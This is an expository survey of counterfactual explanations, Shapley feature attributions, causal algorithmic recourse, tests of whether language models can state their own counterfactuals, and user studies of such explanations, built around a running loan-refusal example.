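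Stating each explanation's contrast case resolves part of the dispute. "You would have needed sufficient income" and "you would have needed a guarantor and savings" are both true of an applicant whose identity is already verified. Either would mislead her only if she took it for the complete reason. The defenders are right that reasons can vary with the contrast case without being arbitrary. The critics' worry still applies to explanations that don't state their contrast case, such as most ranked lists of features.

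Researchers could find out how much variation remains by giving different methods the same contrast case and checking whether their reasons agree. The theorem guarantees that counting and Shapley values agree for decisions and minimal counterfactuals. Whether reasons agree for numerical scores and other methods is an open question. The experiments by Albini and colleagues are a good start, but they cover only tree-based models and three datasets.

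Whether the remaining choice is a serious problem depends on facts that nobody has established for most real systems. One is how many minimal counterfactuals people typically have after the explainer removes those they could not act on. If there are usually two or three, a bank could show them all. Another is whether people who receive the same decision have the same contrast in mind. If most refused applicants want to know the quickest route to approval, a bank could reasonably explain that by default. If they want to know different things, it would have to ask them.

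When neither the facts nor the applicant determines the contrast case, the bank can still commit to a procedure for choosing one before it sees the application. Hinns and colleagues recommend standard, reproducible procedures for this reason. Such a procedure would have to specify the distance measure, which features may change and how to break ties. Two applicants with the same data would then get the same explanation, although another procedure might have given them both a different, equally true one.

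## Whether an explanation describes the model or the world

Such a procedure must also specify what happens to the other features when one changes. If we give the refused applicant a high enough income and leave everything else alone, we learn how the loan program computes its answer. But people with good incomes usually have savings too, so the altered application may describe a very rare kind of applicant. Letting her savings rise with her income is more realistic, but the explanation can then attribute the decision to features that the model never uses.

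### Two ways to fill in a missing feature

Suppose a model has two inputs, x1 and x2, and outputs x1. In the data, x2 always equals x1, and each is 1 half the time and −1 the other half, so both average 0. We want to explain the output when both inputs are 1. That output is 1 above average, and the Shapley values must divide that 1 between the two inputs.

The calculation requires the model's average output when only some features are known, so the explainer has to fill in the others. She can do this *independently*, drawing them from the whole dataset regardless of the known features (also called interventional, marginal or off-manifold). Or she can do it *by correlation*, drawing them only from cases that match the known features (also called observational, conditional or on-manifold).

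| Known features | Average output, filled in independently | Average output, filled in by correlation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| x1 | 1 | 1 |
| x2 | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

If missing values are filled in independently, x1 adds 1 whenever it joins and x2 adds nothing, so their shares are 1 and 0. If they are filled in using the correlation between the features, whichever feature joins first adds 1, because knowing either one reveals the other. Each feature's share is then 1/2, even though the model ignores x2.

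Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use nearly the same example to argue for independent filling-in. They distinguish a person's true features from the numbers entered into the program. The true features may affect one another in ways nobody understands, but the entered numbers affect only the output. We can therefore find out what one number contributes by changing it and leaving the others as they were. This requires no causal knowledge of the world, because we are changing only the program's input.

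They also explain how x2 can get credit even though a Shapley axiom gives none to a feature that makes no difference. The axiom applies to the game, and x2 does make a difference in the game based on correlation, since it reveals x1. But people care about whether x2 makes a difference to the model. Lundberg and Lee had treated filling in features independently only as an approximation to filling them in by correlation. Janzing and colleagues think the approximation was the right method, and that researchers who tried to improve it were mistaken.

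In their experiments on linear models, independent filling-in came closer to the correct shares. But they defined the correct share as the feature's weight times its distance from the average, which is exactly what independent filling-in gives for a linear model. The experiments show how far the two methods diverge but don't settle which one people should prefer.

### The trouble with impossible cases

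The argument for preserving correlations between features is that filling them in independently can create inputs unlike any in the training data, and the model's output on these may be arbitrary. In American census data, for example, one person's "never married" can be combined with another person's "husband".

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, show that this can produce wrong explanations. They generated 10,000 artificial cases with 20 features each. In 99% of the cases, all 20 features were noisy readings of the same hidden value, 0 or 1. In the rest, the first five features were readings of the opposite value, so those five made the case an outlier. They trained a detector that classified every case correctly, then checked whether the five features got the five largest shares. With independent filling-in, the explanation failed this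 check a quarter of the time when there was very little noise and two-thirds of the time when there was the most. Filling in by correlation led to far fewer errors. Independent filling-in does worse because it mixes features from different cases, which creates new outliers that distort the averages.

A company can also use impossible cases to hide a bias. Frye and colleagues trained a network on the census data to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The new network made the same prediction as the old one for 98.5% of people. But the overall share for sex fell to zero when features were filled in independently, while the two networks' explanations were similar when features were filled in by correlation.

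The zero correctly shows that the network no longer responds to the entry for sex. It doesn't prove that the predictions no longer differ between men and women, since the network can infer sex from the other features. But credit assigned by correlation doesn't prove discrimination either, because sex will tend to get some of the credit whenever a model relies on anything correlated with it.

Filling in by correlation also loses information, as the two-feature example shows. A model that outputs x2 would agree with the model that outputs x1 in every recorded case. Filling in by correlation gives both models the same shares, while independent filling-in gives x1 and x2 shares of 1 and 0 for the model that outputs x1, and 0 and 1 for the model that outputs x2. If x1 and x2 ever differ, the two models will behave differently, and only the independent shares would have indicated this beforehand.

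### Letting the purpose decide

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the right method depends on what the explainer wants to learn. They recommend filling in features independently to learn about a particular model, and using the correlations between features to learn about the world through the model. They tested one example of each use.

For the model, they used Lending Club data to predict whether borrowers would default. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, then set the top features to their averages one at a time, up to ten of them, and measured how far the predicted risk fell. The risk fell much further with the independent ranking. This is almost guaranteed for a linear model like theirs, because the independent share measures exactly the effect of setting a feature to its average. The test also assumes that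 applicants can change one feature without affecting the rest.

Their example of explaining the world used gene activity measured in leukaemia patients. They simulated each patient's response to a drug as the summed activity of 40 genes, chosen from 1,000, plus noise. They then trained a linear model that tends to use only one gene from a correlated group. Ranking the genes by correlation-based shares recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by independent shares. A biologist looking for genes to test would rather have the whole group than only the gene the model used.

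When Chen and colleagues instead trained a model that spreads its weights over correlated genes, independent shares recovered the true genes about as well as the correlation-based shares had. Training the model took seconds, while calculating the correlation-based shares had taken six hours.

They also show that an explanation can credit a feature the model doesn't use. They trained a model on survey data from 25,535 people to predict death within five years, leaving out body mass index. When they included body mass index in the explanation anyway, filling in by correlation gave it credit and reduced the credit of the features that the model did use. They suggest using this to check whether a model depends on a sensitive feature that its developers deliberately excluded.

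### Correlation is not causation

Filling in by correlation takes into account which features occur together, but not which causes which. In the two-feature example, each feature's share is 1/2 whether x1 causes x2, x2 causes x1, or something else causes both.

Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, account for causal direction by dropping the symmetry axiom. Their method still fills in missing features by correlation, but it counts only the orders in which causes are added before their effects. Whichever of x1 and x2 causes the other is therefore added first and gets all the credit. If x2 is the cause, it gets the credit even though the model never uses it.

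In their census experiment, they placed age, sex, native country and race before features such as education and marital status. Sex had a fairly small share in the ordinary calculation but the largest share of any feature in this one, because it helps to predict marital status, occupation and working hours. An auditor might find this useful, since it counts the effects of sex on income through other features. This calculation also depends on a correct causal order. The software described in *shapr* (2025), which calculates shares of this kind, requires the user to supply at least a partial order.

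### Where the dispute stands

According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), independent filling-in is the default in recent versions of TreeSHAP, a widely used program for tree-based models, although it can inflate the importance of correlated features. Filling in by correlation is harder because the explainer must estimate how the absent features vary for every possible set of known ones. Two software packages that measure a feature's overall importance in this way don't provide confidence intervals with proven guarantees.

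Using correlation also doesn't fix unstable rankings. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once, and extends the proof to correlation-based shares. Its experiments are less informative on this point because they compare two modes of the SHAP software, and neither mode fills in features exactly by correlation.

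People may find the less realistic method easier to follow. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), analysts gave the highest clarity rating to a version that fills in each absent feature separately. This breaks the correlations among the absent features as well, so impossible cases become even more common.

*Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) proposes a compromise called ManifoldShap, which estimates the causal contribution of each feature but runs the model only on realistic cases. A company could no longer hide a bias by changing how its model treats unrealistic cases. Its estimates were also less sensitive to shifts in the data than those of other methods restricted to realistic cases. But if two features x1 and x2 are equal in every realistic case, no method restricted to those cases can show which of the two the model uses.

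### When the applicant acts on the explanation

The choice has more practical consequences for *recourse*, the actions a person could take to turn a refusal into an approval. Suppose a bank approves anyone whose salary and savings add up to at least 75,000, and that people's savings are half their salary. An applicant earns 40,000 and has 20,000 in savings. If we change only her salary, it must rise by 15,000. If we let her savings rise with it, her salary must rise by only 10,000, because a salary of 50,000 brings savings of 25,000.

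Both figures are correct. The 15 describes the bank's program, which would approve someone with a salary of 55 and savings of 20. The 10 describes what would happen to this applicant if she keeps saving at the same rate.

Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, argue that an applicant who wants to act needs the second kind of figure. Instead of the nearest approved input, they search for the cheapest action:

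min over actions a: cost(a), subject to approval of x(a)

Here x(a) is the applicant's situation after the action and its effects. They calculate it with a structural causal model, much as we calculated the savings of someone with a higher income at the start. A feature that she changes directly takes its new value. Any other feature i becomes

new value = old value + f_i(new causes) − f_i(old causes)

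where f_i is the part of its equation that depends on other features. For the applicant's savings, this is 20 + 25 − 20 = 25.

They prove that someone who changes only the features that differ in the nearest counterfactual will in general reach that counterfactual only if those features affect no others. In the invented example, a raise of 15 would increase her savings to 27.5 and her total to 82.5, which is well over the limit, so she would have worked harder than necessary. Side effects can also hurt an applicant's chances. A better-paid job raises her income but resets her length of employment, which the lender may also count.

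They also prove that the easiest action never requires more effort than the one based on the nearest counterfactual, as long as that one is feasible. This is true almost by definition, because the search for the easiest action includes it. For 50 people whom a model had rated as bad risks in German credit data, the actions based on counterfactuals required an average of 39% more effort with one type of model and 65% more with another. According to the counterfactual, one 32-year-old man would have had to wait six years. The causal method recommended waiting one year and borrowing $800 less, which would also have shortened his repayment period. But the researchers obtained their causal equations by fitting straight lines to the data, and nobody followed the advice, so the reductions in effort depend on those equations being accurate.

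The nearest counterfactual and the causal method answer different questions, so the causal method doesn't make the nearest counterfactual wrong. *A Survey of Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Barthe and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes the question of which profile would have got the loan from the question of which actions would have led to that profile. The explainer can answer the first by knowing only how the model turns inputs into outputs, but to answer the second she also needs to know how the inputs affect each other. Most of the more than 50 methods reviewed in the survey answer only the question about profiles.

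### When nobody knows the causal model

A bank has its own program but rarely knows how its applicants' savings depend on their salaries. *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2020) proves that when an action affects other features, recourse can't in general be guaranteed without the true equations, however much data is available. This is because two causal models can make the same predictions about everything anyone could observe, even in a randomised experiment, and still give different answers about what would have happened to one person. The therapy example had the same problem and needed an assumption about chance to resolve it.

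They measured the damage on simulated loan applicants, for whom they knew the true equations. Their results for one of the lender's models were:

| Causal knowledge used | Recommendations that worked | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| True equations | 100% | 15.8 |
| Fitted straight lines | 19% | 15.4 |
| Fitted curves | 41% | 15.6 |
| Many possible equations, averaged | 100% | 18.0 |
| Average effect on similar people | 94% | 23.7 |

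This was the hardest of the lender's three models. With the other two, even recommendations based on the straight lines worked for 80% and 94% of applicants. Still, an applicant who spent years following advice from the second row would probably be refused again.

The last two rows show the remedies that Karimi and colleagues propose. They consider a range of possible results for each action instead of relying on one set of equations. They recommend an action only if the average predicted score, minus a safety margin, is high enough for approval. The margin grows with the uncertainty, which is why the recommendations require larger changes.

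Both remedies assume that the causal graph is known, even if the equations are not. *Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity* (Li and Sinnott, 2026) considers what to recommend when several graphs are possible. Its "worst-case" version looks for a low-effort action that works under every graph, and its "graph-weighted" version accepts one that works under graphs that together make up a chosen share of the total weight.

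In the invented example, one graph might have salary affecting savings, while in another both depend on family wealth, so a raise doesn't affect savings. A raise of 10 works only under the first graph, but a raise of 15 works under both. If the bank gives the first graph a weight of 90% and requires only that a raise work under graphs with a combined weight of 80%, it can recommend the smaller raise. If there is also a third graph, in which better-paid work means moving to a city where the applicant's savings would fall as fast as her salary rose, no raise works under all three. Li and Sinnott found the same pattern in their experiments. Dropping the requirement that an action work under every graph could reduce the change people had to make and give more of them a valid recommendation, though some may then act on the wrong graph.

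An action can also change the outcome the lender is trying to predict. Paying off debts, for example, may make someone more likely to repay a new loan, while opening an extra account to get the program's approval may not. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) models both the features and the real outcome as responding to the advice, but it too assumes a known causal model and leaves uncertainty about the graph to future work.

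### Agents and their surrogates

For a reinforcement learning agent, "the world" is its environment. Explanations built on causal graphs describe that environment directly, and they would be just as true if the agent had chosen its actions at random.

Surrogates come closer to describing the agent. The decision trees used for distal explanations predicted between 68% and 97% of the agents' actions, but even 97% agreement doesn't show that a tree predicts an action for the same reasons the agent takes it. In the census experiment, two networks agreed on 98.5% of people, but one responded to the entry for sex and the other barely did. In the two-feature example, a surrogate that uses x2 would perfectly match the predictions of a model that uses x1, but would give the wrong reason every time.

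A surrogate's average accuracy is also a poor measure of its accuracy in the cases people ask about. Users tend to ask why when an action surprises them, and a surrogate may be least accurate for the agent's unusual actions. If it copies 97% of the agent's actions in a long game, the 3% it gets wrong could include most of the ones that puzzled a spectator.

When the agent itself is available, a simple part of the remedy is to test the explanation on it. If the tree's explanation is that the agent would have built barracks had it owned two instead of three, we can give the agent's network that altered state and see what it does. This tests the claim about the agent's behaviour, but not how the network arrives at its choice. The altered state may also be one that the agent could never reach, such as a large army with no barracks to train it. We would then learn something about the network,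 but perhaps nothing about how the agent plays.

### Which purpose calls for which answer

Developers looking for errors need to know what the model does with its inputs, so they should change features independently. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* also recommends this for debugging. The same method suits someone contesting a decision, since the European Court of Justice requires a company to describe the procedure it actually applied. Changing features independently can produce impossible cases, but the explainer can reduce this problem by using real people as references and checking how the model behaves on the resulting combinations of features.

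An auditor looking for discrimination should calculate the shares both ways. If sex has no share when features change independently but a substantial one when their correlations are included, the model may be using other features as a stand-in for sex. The auditor then has to find those features and decide whether the lender has a good reason to use them.

Correlation is more useful to scientists who use a model to study a disease, because they don't care which of several related genes the model used. They get a list of candidate genes for experiments, and a gene can belong on that list because it is correlated with a cause.

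Someone deciding what to do next needs a causal model, and neither way of filling in features provides one. Salary and savings may rise together in the data even if a raise wouldn't increase this applicant's savings. If the bank doesn't know whether it would, it can still tell her that the program adds salary to savings and requires a total of 75. She probably knows better than the bank how much of a raise she would save.

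## Whether language models can state their own counterfactuals

If the bank used a language model to decide on loans, the refused applicant could ask the model what would have changed its answer. This would be much easier than the methods described so far, since it takes one prompt and no access to the model's internal workings. Some researchers hope that these explanations will also be true. Others expect a model trained on thousands of explanations of refused loans to produce a convincing one whether or not it has anything to do with the decision.

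Researchers can test which is right, because a counterfactual makes a claim about how the model would behave.

### How the test works

The test has three steps:

1. The model answers a question about some input.
2. The researcher asks it to change the input so that its answer would have been different. The result is a *self-generated counterfactual*.
3. The researcher gives the changed input to the model in a new conversation, which contains nothing from the first two steps.

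The counterfactual is *valid* if the model now gives the intended answer. It is *minimal* if no smaller change would also produce that answer. Checking validity takes one extra run, but checking minimality requires the model's answers for every smaller change.

Suppose the bank's language model follows the loan rule exactly. It refuses the applicant who has none of the five features, then writes that it would have approved her with a verified identity, sufficient income and a phone contract. In a new conversation, it does approve an application with those three features, so the counterfactual is valid. But it also approves one with only a verified identity and sufficient income, so the counterfactual changes more features than necessary and isn't minimal. The applicant now believes that the phone contract matters. If the model had listed only sufficient income, the counterfactual would have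 been invalid, because the model would still have refused her with that change.

### The right direction but the wrong distance

The loan rule has only 32 possible applications, so we can check every smaller change. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, used the same idea on a larger scale. They designed three tasks with 1,600 to 1,936 possible cases each and collected each model's answer to every case, so they could look up the smallest change that would have altered any answer. The models had to judge:

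- whether a person earns more than $50,000, from age and education;
- whether a house costs more than $1.5 million, from its area and its numbers of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors;
- whether a patient has heart disease, from age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol.

It didn't matter whether these judgments were correct, since the test concerns only what the model would have answered.

The study tested seven models: Gemma 2 27B, Llama 3.3 70B, two versions of DeepSeek-R1 (32B and 70B), Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1 and o3. The distance between two cases is the difference in each feature divided by that feature's range, averaged over all features. A counterfactual's overshoot is its distance from the original case minus the distance of the smallest change that works. An overshoot of 1 would span the whole range of every feature.

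The seven models were first asked for any change that would alter the answer and then, separately, for the smallest such change. The table averages the results over the models and gives the overshoot only for valid counterfactuals.

| Task | Any change: valid | Any change: overshoot | Smallest change: valid | Smallest change: overshoot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 97% | 0.13 | 36% | 0.02 |
| House prices | 96% | 0.36 | 20% | 0.03 |
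| Heart disease | 98% | 0.36 | 27% | 0.02 |

When the models could make any change, they usually made one so large that it was almost certain to work. When asked to turn a cheaper house into one worth over $1.5 million, o3 chose the largest house available, with 10,000 square feet and the maximum number of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors, in 46% of cases. This is a valid counterfactual, but it reveals almost nothing about where o3's valuation crosses $1.5 million.

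When asked for the smallest change, the models usually changed too little. Claude Sonnet 3.7 did best, with 67% valid counterfactuals on the income task, and no model got above 41% on the other two tasks. No model found the exact smallest change in more than 32% of cases. Changing too little is more dangerous than changing too much, because a doctor who reads that slightly lower blood pressure would have changed the prediction may conclude that the patient is close to the decision threshold when he is far from it.

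Mayne and colleagues tested whether the models failed because their answers were too unstable for a smallest change to exist. They reworded the income question in 50 ways for Llama 3.3 70B, and 91.4% of its invalid counterfactuals remained invalid under every wording. Difficulty with the distance formula, which the prompt included, may explain some of the weaker models' errors. In a separate test, these models picked the closest of four houses only 58% to 72% of the time. But o3 was right every time and still failed to produce valid small changes in most cases.

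The remaining explanation is that the models don't predict their own answers. In the 30 reasoning texts the researchers read, which DeepSeek-R1 70B wrote before answering, it reasoned about what makes houses expensive but never about how it would answer. When they gave it a six-step plan that included predicting its own answer to at least five candidates, validity rose only from 21% to 23%. They point out that ordinary training never rewards a model for predicting how it would answer in a separate conversation.

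### When the earlier conversation is still visible

Step 3 needs a new conversation because a model's answer can depend on what it has just written. *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar, 2025) measured this effect in seven open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, from the Llama 3, Gemma 2, Mistral and DeepSeek-R1 families. The six datasets covered decisions about people, income, the sentiment of tweets and film reviews, the relation between two sentences, and school mathematics.

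Most models could produce a counterfactual when asked. It was usually valid for most tasks, but in mathematics most models had single-digit validity. In one problem, someone puts 2 pounds of jelly beans in a box, adds brownies until the weight triples, adds another 2 pounds of jelly beans, and then adds gummy worms until the weight doubles. Llama 3.1 70B correctly answered 16. It was then asked to change the problem so that the answer would be 25, which it could have done by changing the first 2 pounds to 3.5. It changed them to 3 instead, which makes the correct answer 22. In a new conversation, the model's own answer to the changed problem was 26.

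Mathematics is a harder test than sentiment because the model has to reach one particular number, whereas any sufficiently positive rewrite of a film review succeeds.

Validity on the mathematics problems rose considerably when the first two steps stayed visible. On the income task, it rose from 67% to 99% for Llama 3.3 70B and from 53% to 99% for Mistral Small 24B. The visible steps included the answer that the changed input was meant to produce, so the models' agreement is poor evidence that the counterfactual was right. But on the decisions about people, which included loans, validity for Llama 3.3 70B fell from 90% to 77%. An applicant who checks a counterfactual by asking about it in the same chat may therefore get a different answer from the one her next application will get.

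### Larger models and different prompts

It is less clear whether larger models explain themselves better. Dehghanighobadi and colleagues write that the smaller models tended to produce valid counterfactuals more often. But on the decisions about people, 90% of the larger Llama model's counterfactuals were valid, compared with 33% of the smaller one's, and the larger Gemma model also did better than the smaller one. Mayne and colleagues found no clear relationship between a model's general ability and its results.

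*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) examined the effect of model size more systematically, using four LLaMA-3 models and six Qwen-2.5 models. The models judged whether a film review is positive and whether one text implies another. The table shows how often a model's edits changed its own answers, averaged over three types of prompt.

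| Model | Film reviews | Whether one text implies another |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3, 1B | 4% | 20% |
| LLaMA-3, 70B | 89% | 88% |
| Qwen-2.5, 1.5B | 12% | 51% |
| Qwen-2.5, 72B | 87% | 94% |

Each doubling in model size added about 12 percentage points. The larger models' edits also fell more often on words that people had marked as evidence for the answer.

The basic prompt stated the original answer and asked for a minimal edit that would change it. In a second version, the model could also see the conversation where it gave that answer, although the final check was still separate. This version had the highest success rate in 12 of 20 comparisons. A third version asked the model to list the words that led to its answer and then edit only those. These edits were usually smaller and closer to the evidence people had marked, but they did not reliably change the answer more often. With the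 largest Qwen model, success on film reviews fell from 94% to 83%. A prompt can therefore make an explanation seem more sensible to people but less accurate about the model.

Both groups asked for minimal changes, but their tasks differed, which probably accounts for much of the gap between these success rates and the failures that Mayne and colleagues found. A model can turn "dull, predictable" into "engaging, enjoyable" by knowing only which words are positive, but to change a number by just enough, it must know where its own threshold lies. Kalyvas and colleagues could measure how close an edit was to the original text, but they could not check whether a smaller edit would have worked, because a text can be edited in too many ways.

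A model can also have a high success rate without knowing anything special about itself. The largest Qwen model did best on film reviews with the basic prompt, which mentioned "the classifier" but didn't tell the model that it was the classifier. A person who rewrote the reviews to sound enthusiastic would probably succeed almost as often. A better test of self-knowledge would compare a model's counterfactuals for itself with those that another equally capable model writes for it.

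The newest models in these three studies are o3 and GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in April 2025. Even the 2026 study used older model families. The results therefore don't establish how well the frontier models of 2026 can state their own counterfactuals, and extrapolating is risky because the findings on model size conflict.

### Training models to explain themselves

Extra training might teach models to predict their own answers if ordinary training does not. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, tried this with Tulu-2 7B and 13B, which are based on Llama 2. No one has a set of explanations known to be faithful, so they built approximate ones from each model's behaviour. They used erasure, as Yin and Neubig did, to find the word whose removal most lowered the probability of the model's answer.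 To make a counterfactual, they replaced this word with one that suggested the model's second most likely answer. For example, "I hate waking up early" might become "I love waking up early."

They trained the models on 50,000 such examples, mixed with 10,000 from the models' original training to preserve their other skills. The table shows how often a one-word edit changed a model's answer before and after training.

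| Task | 7B, before | 7B, after | 13B, before | 13B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of tweets | 17% | 24% | 30% | 60% |
| Relation between two sentences | 8% | 17% | 24% | 19% |
| Topic of news headlines | 9% | 25% | 5% | 42% |

Five of the six results improved, some greatly. Training on the tasks' correct answers did not have this effect, so practice at the tasks alone does not explain the gains. Training on one type of explanation also improved scores on another. A model trained to name the most influential word became better at writing counterfactuals, though it had not practised them.

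Even after training, most of the models' one-word edits failed, partly because many texts have no single word that would change the answer. When the models could edit any number of words, success on tweets rose from 35% to 50% for the larger model but fell slightly for the smaller one. Training on counterfactuals for one task did little to improve counterfactuals on another. A bank might therefore have to train its model specifically on loan decisions, which would require access to the model.

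### Predicting the answer to another question

A self-explanation can be useful without containing a counterfactual if it helps people predict what the model will do in other cases. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) calls this *counterfactual simulatability*. If a model answers that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, a reader would expect it to answer that penguins can fly too. If it does, the explanation is a good guide to the model's behavior, even though it is factually wrong.

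One study had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answer yes-or-no questions that require several facts, choose the better of two replies to a post, and explain their answers. For each explanation, a language model wrote related questions, and people judged what answer, if any, the explanation implied for each one. An explanation's *precision* is the share of these implied answers that matched the model's actual answers. Its *generality* is the variety of questions for which it implied an answer.

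Precision was about 80% on the yes-or-no questions, where guessing would give 50%. In one failure, GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because people there seldom eat pork, but it answered no when asked whether pork belly is hard to find there. Explanations written before the answer were not substantially more precise than those written afterwards.

A more hopeful reading is possible, because 80% is well above chance and the content of the explanations clearly mattered. When the researchers made a model justify an answer it had not chosen, precision fell from 83% to 38%. Some of the remaining errors may be the readers' own, since they agreed only moderately about what an explanation implied.

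But precision did not correlate with how correct and coherent people found an explanation. So users can't identify reliable explanations by how good they sound, and training a model to write explanations that people approve of may not make its explanations more accurate.

The 80% also includes answers that people could have predicted without any explanation, because they know the subject and expect the model to be right. Two later studies account for this by asking for a prediction before and after showing the explanation, and crediting the explanation only with the improvement. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, use both people and language models as predictors. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) compares a model's own reasons with feature scores put into words.

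### What a random answer would have been

All these tests assume that the model would have given one particular answer. But language models usually choose each *token*, a word or piece of a word, at random according to calculated probabilities. A setting called the *temperature* controls how random the choice is, and at zero the model gives roughly the same answer every time.

Suppose the bank's model approves an application in 40% of runs, and would approve it in 70% if the applicant's income were higher. In one run, the model rejects the application. Would it have approved the application in that same run if the applicant's income had been higher?

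The simplest method is to run the model on the changed application, which gives a 70% chance of approval. In 2025, Chatzi and colleagues and Ravfogel and colleagues proposed holding the randomness fixed instead. They use the Gumbel-Max model, the same assumption about chance that Tsirtsis and colleagues applied to therapy sessions. The refusal rules out the 40% of draws that would have led to approval of the original application. Of the remaining 60%, half would lead to approval with the higher income, so her chance is 50%.

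Beckers (2025) defends the simple method in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*. He treats each token as truly random given the text before it, with no hidden number that determines the outcome. Since every token depends on the whole prompt, on this view the model's answer to one prompt carries no information about how it would have answered another. He proves that, in such a causal model, the counterfactual probabilities equal the ordinary probabilities for the changed prompt.

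Computers use hidden numbers that programs generate from a starting value, such as the time of day. But Beckers argues that taking these numbers literally would make the answer depend on irrelevant details, such as whether the applicant applied on a Tuesday or a Wednesday. The Gumbel-Max model doesn't describe this process. It is one of many ways to hold randomness fixed, and others that share its main property, counterfactual stability, can give different probabilities.

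Anyone with access to a model can run it again, but holding the randomness fixed requires control over how it samples, which the most popular commercial models don't allow. Fixed randomness is useful for comparing two models, because it removes differences due to luck and so requires fewer runs. For explanations, Beckers considers it a disadvantage, because it favours answers close to the original and makes it harder to find changes that lead to a different answer.

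The simple method seems right for the loan applicant, because the random numbers behind a refusal contain no facts about her, and her next application will get new ones. In the therapy example, by contrast, the unexplained part of the outcome stood for facts about the patient, which would have been the same in a different session.

A counterfactual is then valid only if it makes the other answer likely enough, and someone has to choose the threshold. The higher income would count at a threshold of 60% but not at 80%. The bank should also run the original application several times. If the model approves it in 40% of runs, the refusal was partly bad luck, and the applicant might want to know that she could apply again.

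## Whether these explanations help people

A counterfactual can be true of the bank's program and name changes the applicant could make, but still not help her. Citing Miller's review, researchers argue that people should find a computer's contrasts easy to understand because people explain things to each other by contrast. But a friend who explains something to us usually knows what we are wondering about, while a program picks its contrast by a distance measure or a set of references. Its explanation may resemble a human one without serving the same purpose, and only experiments can show whether it does.

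"Help" can also mean at least four things, which studies often mix:

- The applicant likes the explanation.
- She can predict what the program would decide in other cases.
- She makes a better decision, such as what to change before she reapplies.
- She trusts the program appropriately, relying on it when it is right and doubting it when it is wrong.

A polite, readable letter might please her without achieving any of the rest.

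### How much testing there has been

In 2021 Mark Keane and colleagues reviewed 117 papers on counterfactual explanation, 100 of which proposed a method. Of the 117, 36 included a user study of some kind, 25 (21%) tested a particular method on users, and only 7 compared one method with another. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues, 2025) cites the 21% figure as the share of studies that included tests on users.

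Keane and colleagues listed five deficits:

- Users: few researchers tested their methods on people, and the share was falling as the field grew.
- Plausibility: researchers defined it by intuition. A house with 2.3 rooms is very close to one with 2, but it makes no sense to a buyer.
- Sparsity: nobody agreed on how many features a good counterfactual should change. Proposals ranged from 1 to 30, while early tests by one group suggested that people prefer two or three changes to one.
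- Coverage: only 22% of the methods came with figures on how reliably they produce good explanations over a range of cases.
- Comparison: only 40% of the method papers included any comparative test, and some of these compared only versions of the same algorithm.

The number of algorithms has since passed 350, according to *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach* (Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos, 2025). That figure doesn't show how many of the newer ones anyone has tested on users.

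### What people prefer

Most of these algorithms look for the nearest counterfactual, so it matters whether people want the nearest one. In a pilot study, Choudhury and colleagues showed 20 paid online workers 20 refused loan applications, each with two routes to approval. One was the nearest counterfactual by the ordinary measure, which adds up the changes without weighting them. The other had the smaller total when harder-to-change features counted for more, using weights the researchers chose. The workers preferred the first route in 63.81% of cases.

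Picking at random would have given 50%, so nearness predicted their choices, but not well. The researchers also used only pairs on which the two measures disagreed, so the figure doesn't show how often people would pick the nearest counterfactual from all the available ones.

The workers' comments showed that they disagreed about what was hard. One would rather have moved from a private employer to a government job than borrowed less. So in a second study, Choudhury and colleagues estimated separate weights for each of 41 people from 25 choices that each person made in an interview. The weighted distance is

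sum over features i of: w_i · |x_i − x′_i| / range_i

where w_i is how hard this person finds it to change feature i. Suppose one route raises income by 0.2 of its range and another cuts the loan by 0.3 of its range. Unweighted, the raise is nearer. For someone who finds income twice as hard to change, the raise counts as 0.4, and the smaller loan is nearer.

In a second interview, people chose the route that was nearest by their own weights over the one nearest by the ordinary measure 80.2% of the time. They also had limits on what they would change, and one would not accept a raise of more than 20% because it would mean finding a new job. Rounding the numbers made no difference. The loans were imagined, but the result supports Barocas and colleagues' point that a lender can't tell from its data what is easy for a particular applicant.

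Standard measures other than nearness might match people's judgments better. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (Liedeker, Ell and colleagues, 2026) compared seven standard measures with 167 people's ratings of 85 counterfactuals. Each counterfactual concerned whether a mushroom is poisonous, how obese someone is, or whether a patient has heart disease. About 24 people rated each one for accuracy, clarity, plausibility, detail and satisfaction, and the researchers averaged the five ratings.

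Across all 85 counterfactuals, only the trust score correlated significantly with the ratings, at 0.31. This score is high when a counterfactual lies closer to real cases of its new class than to cases of any other class. The other six measures had correlations below 0.1 in absolute value. Liedeker and colleagues also trained models to predict the ratings from combinations of measures, but on average these models did worse than guessing the mean rating every time.

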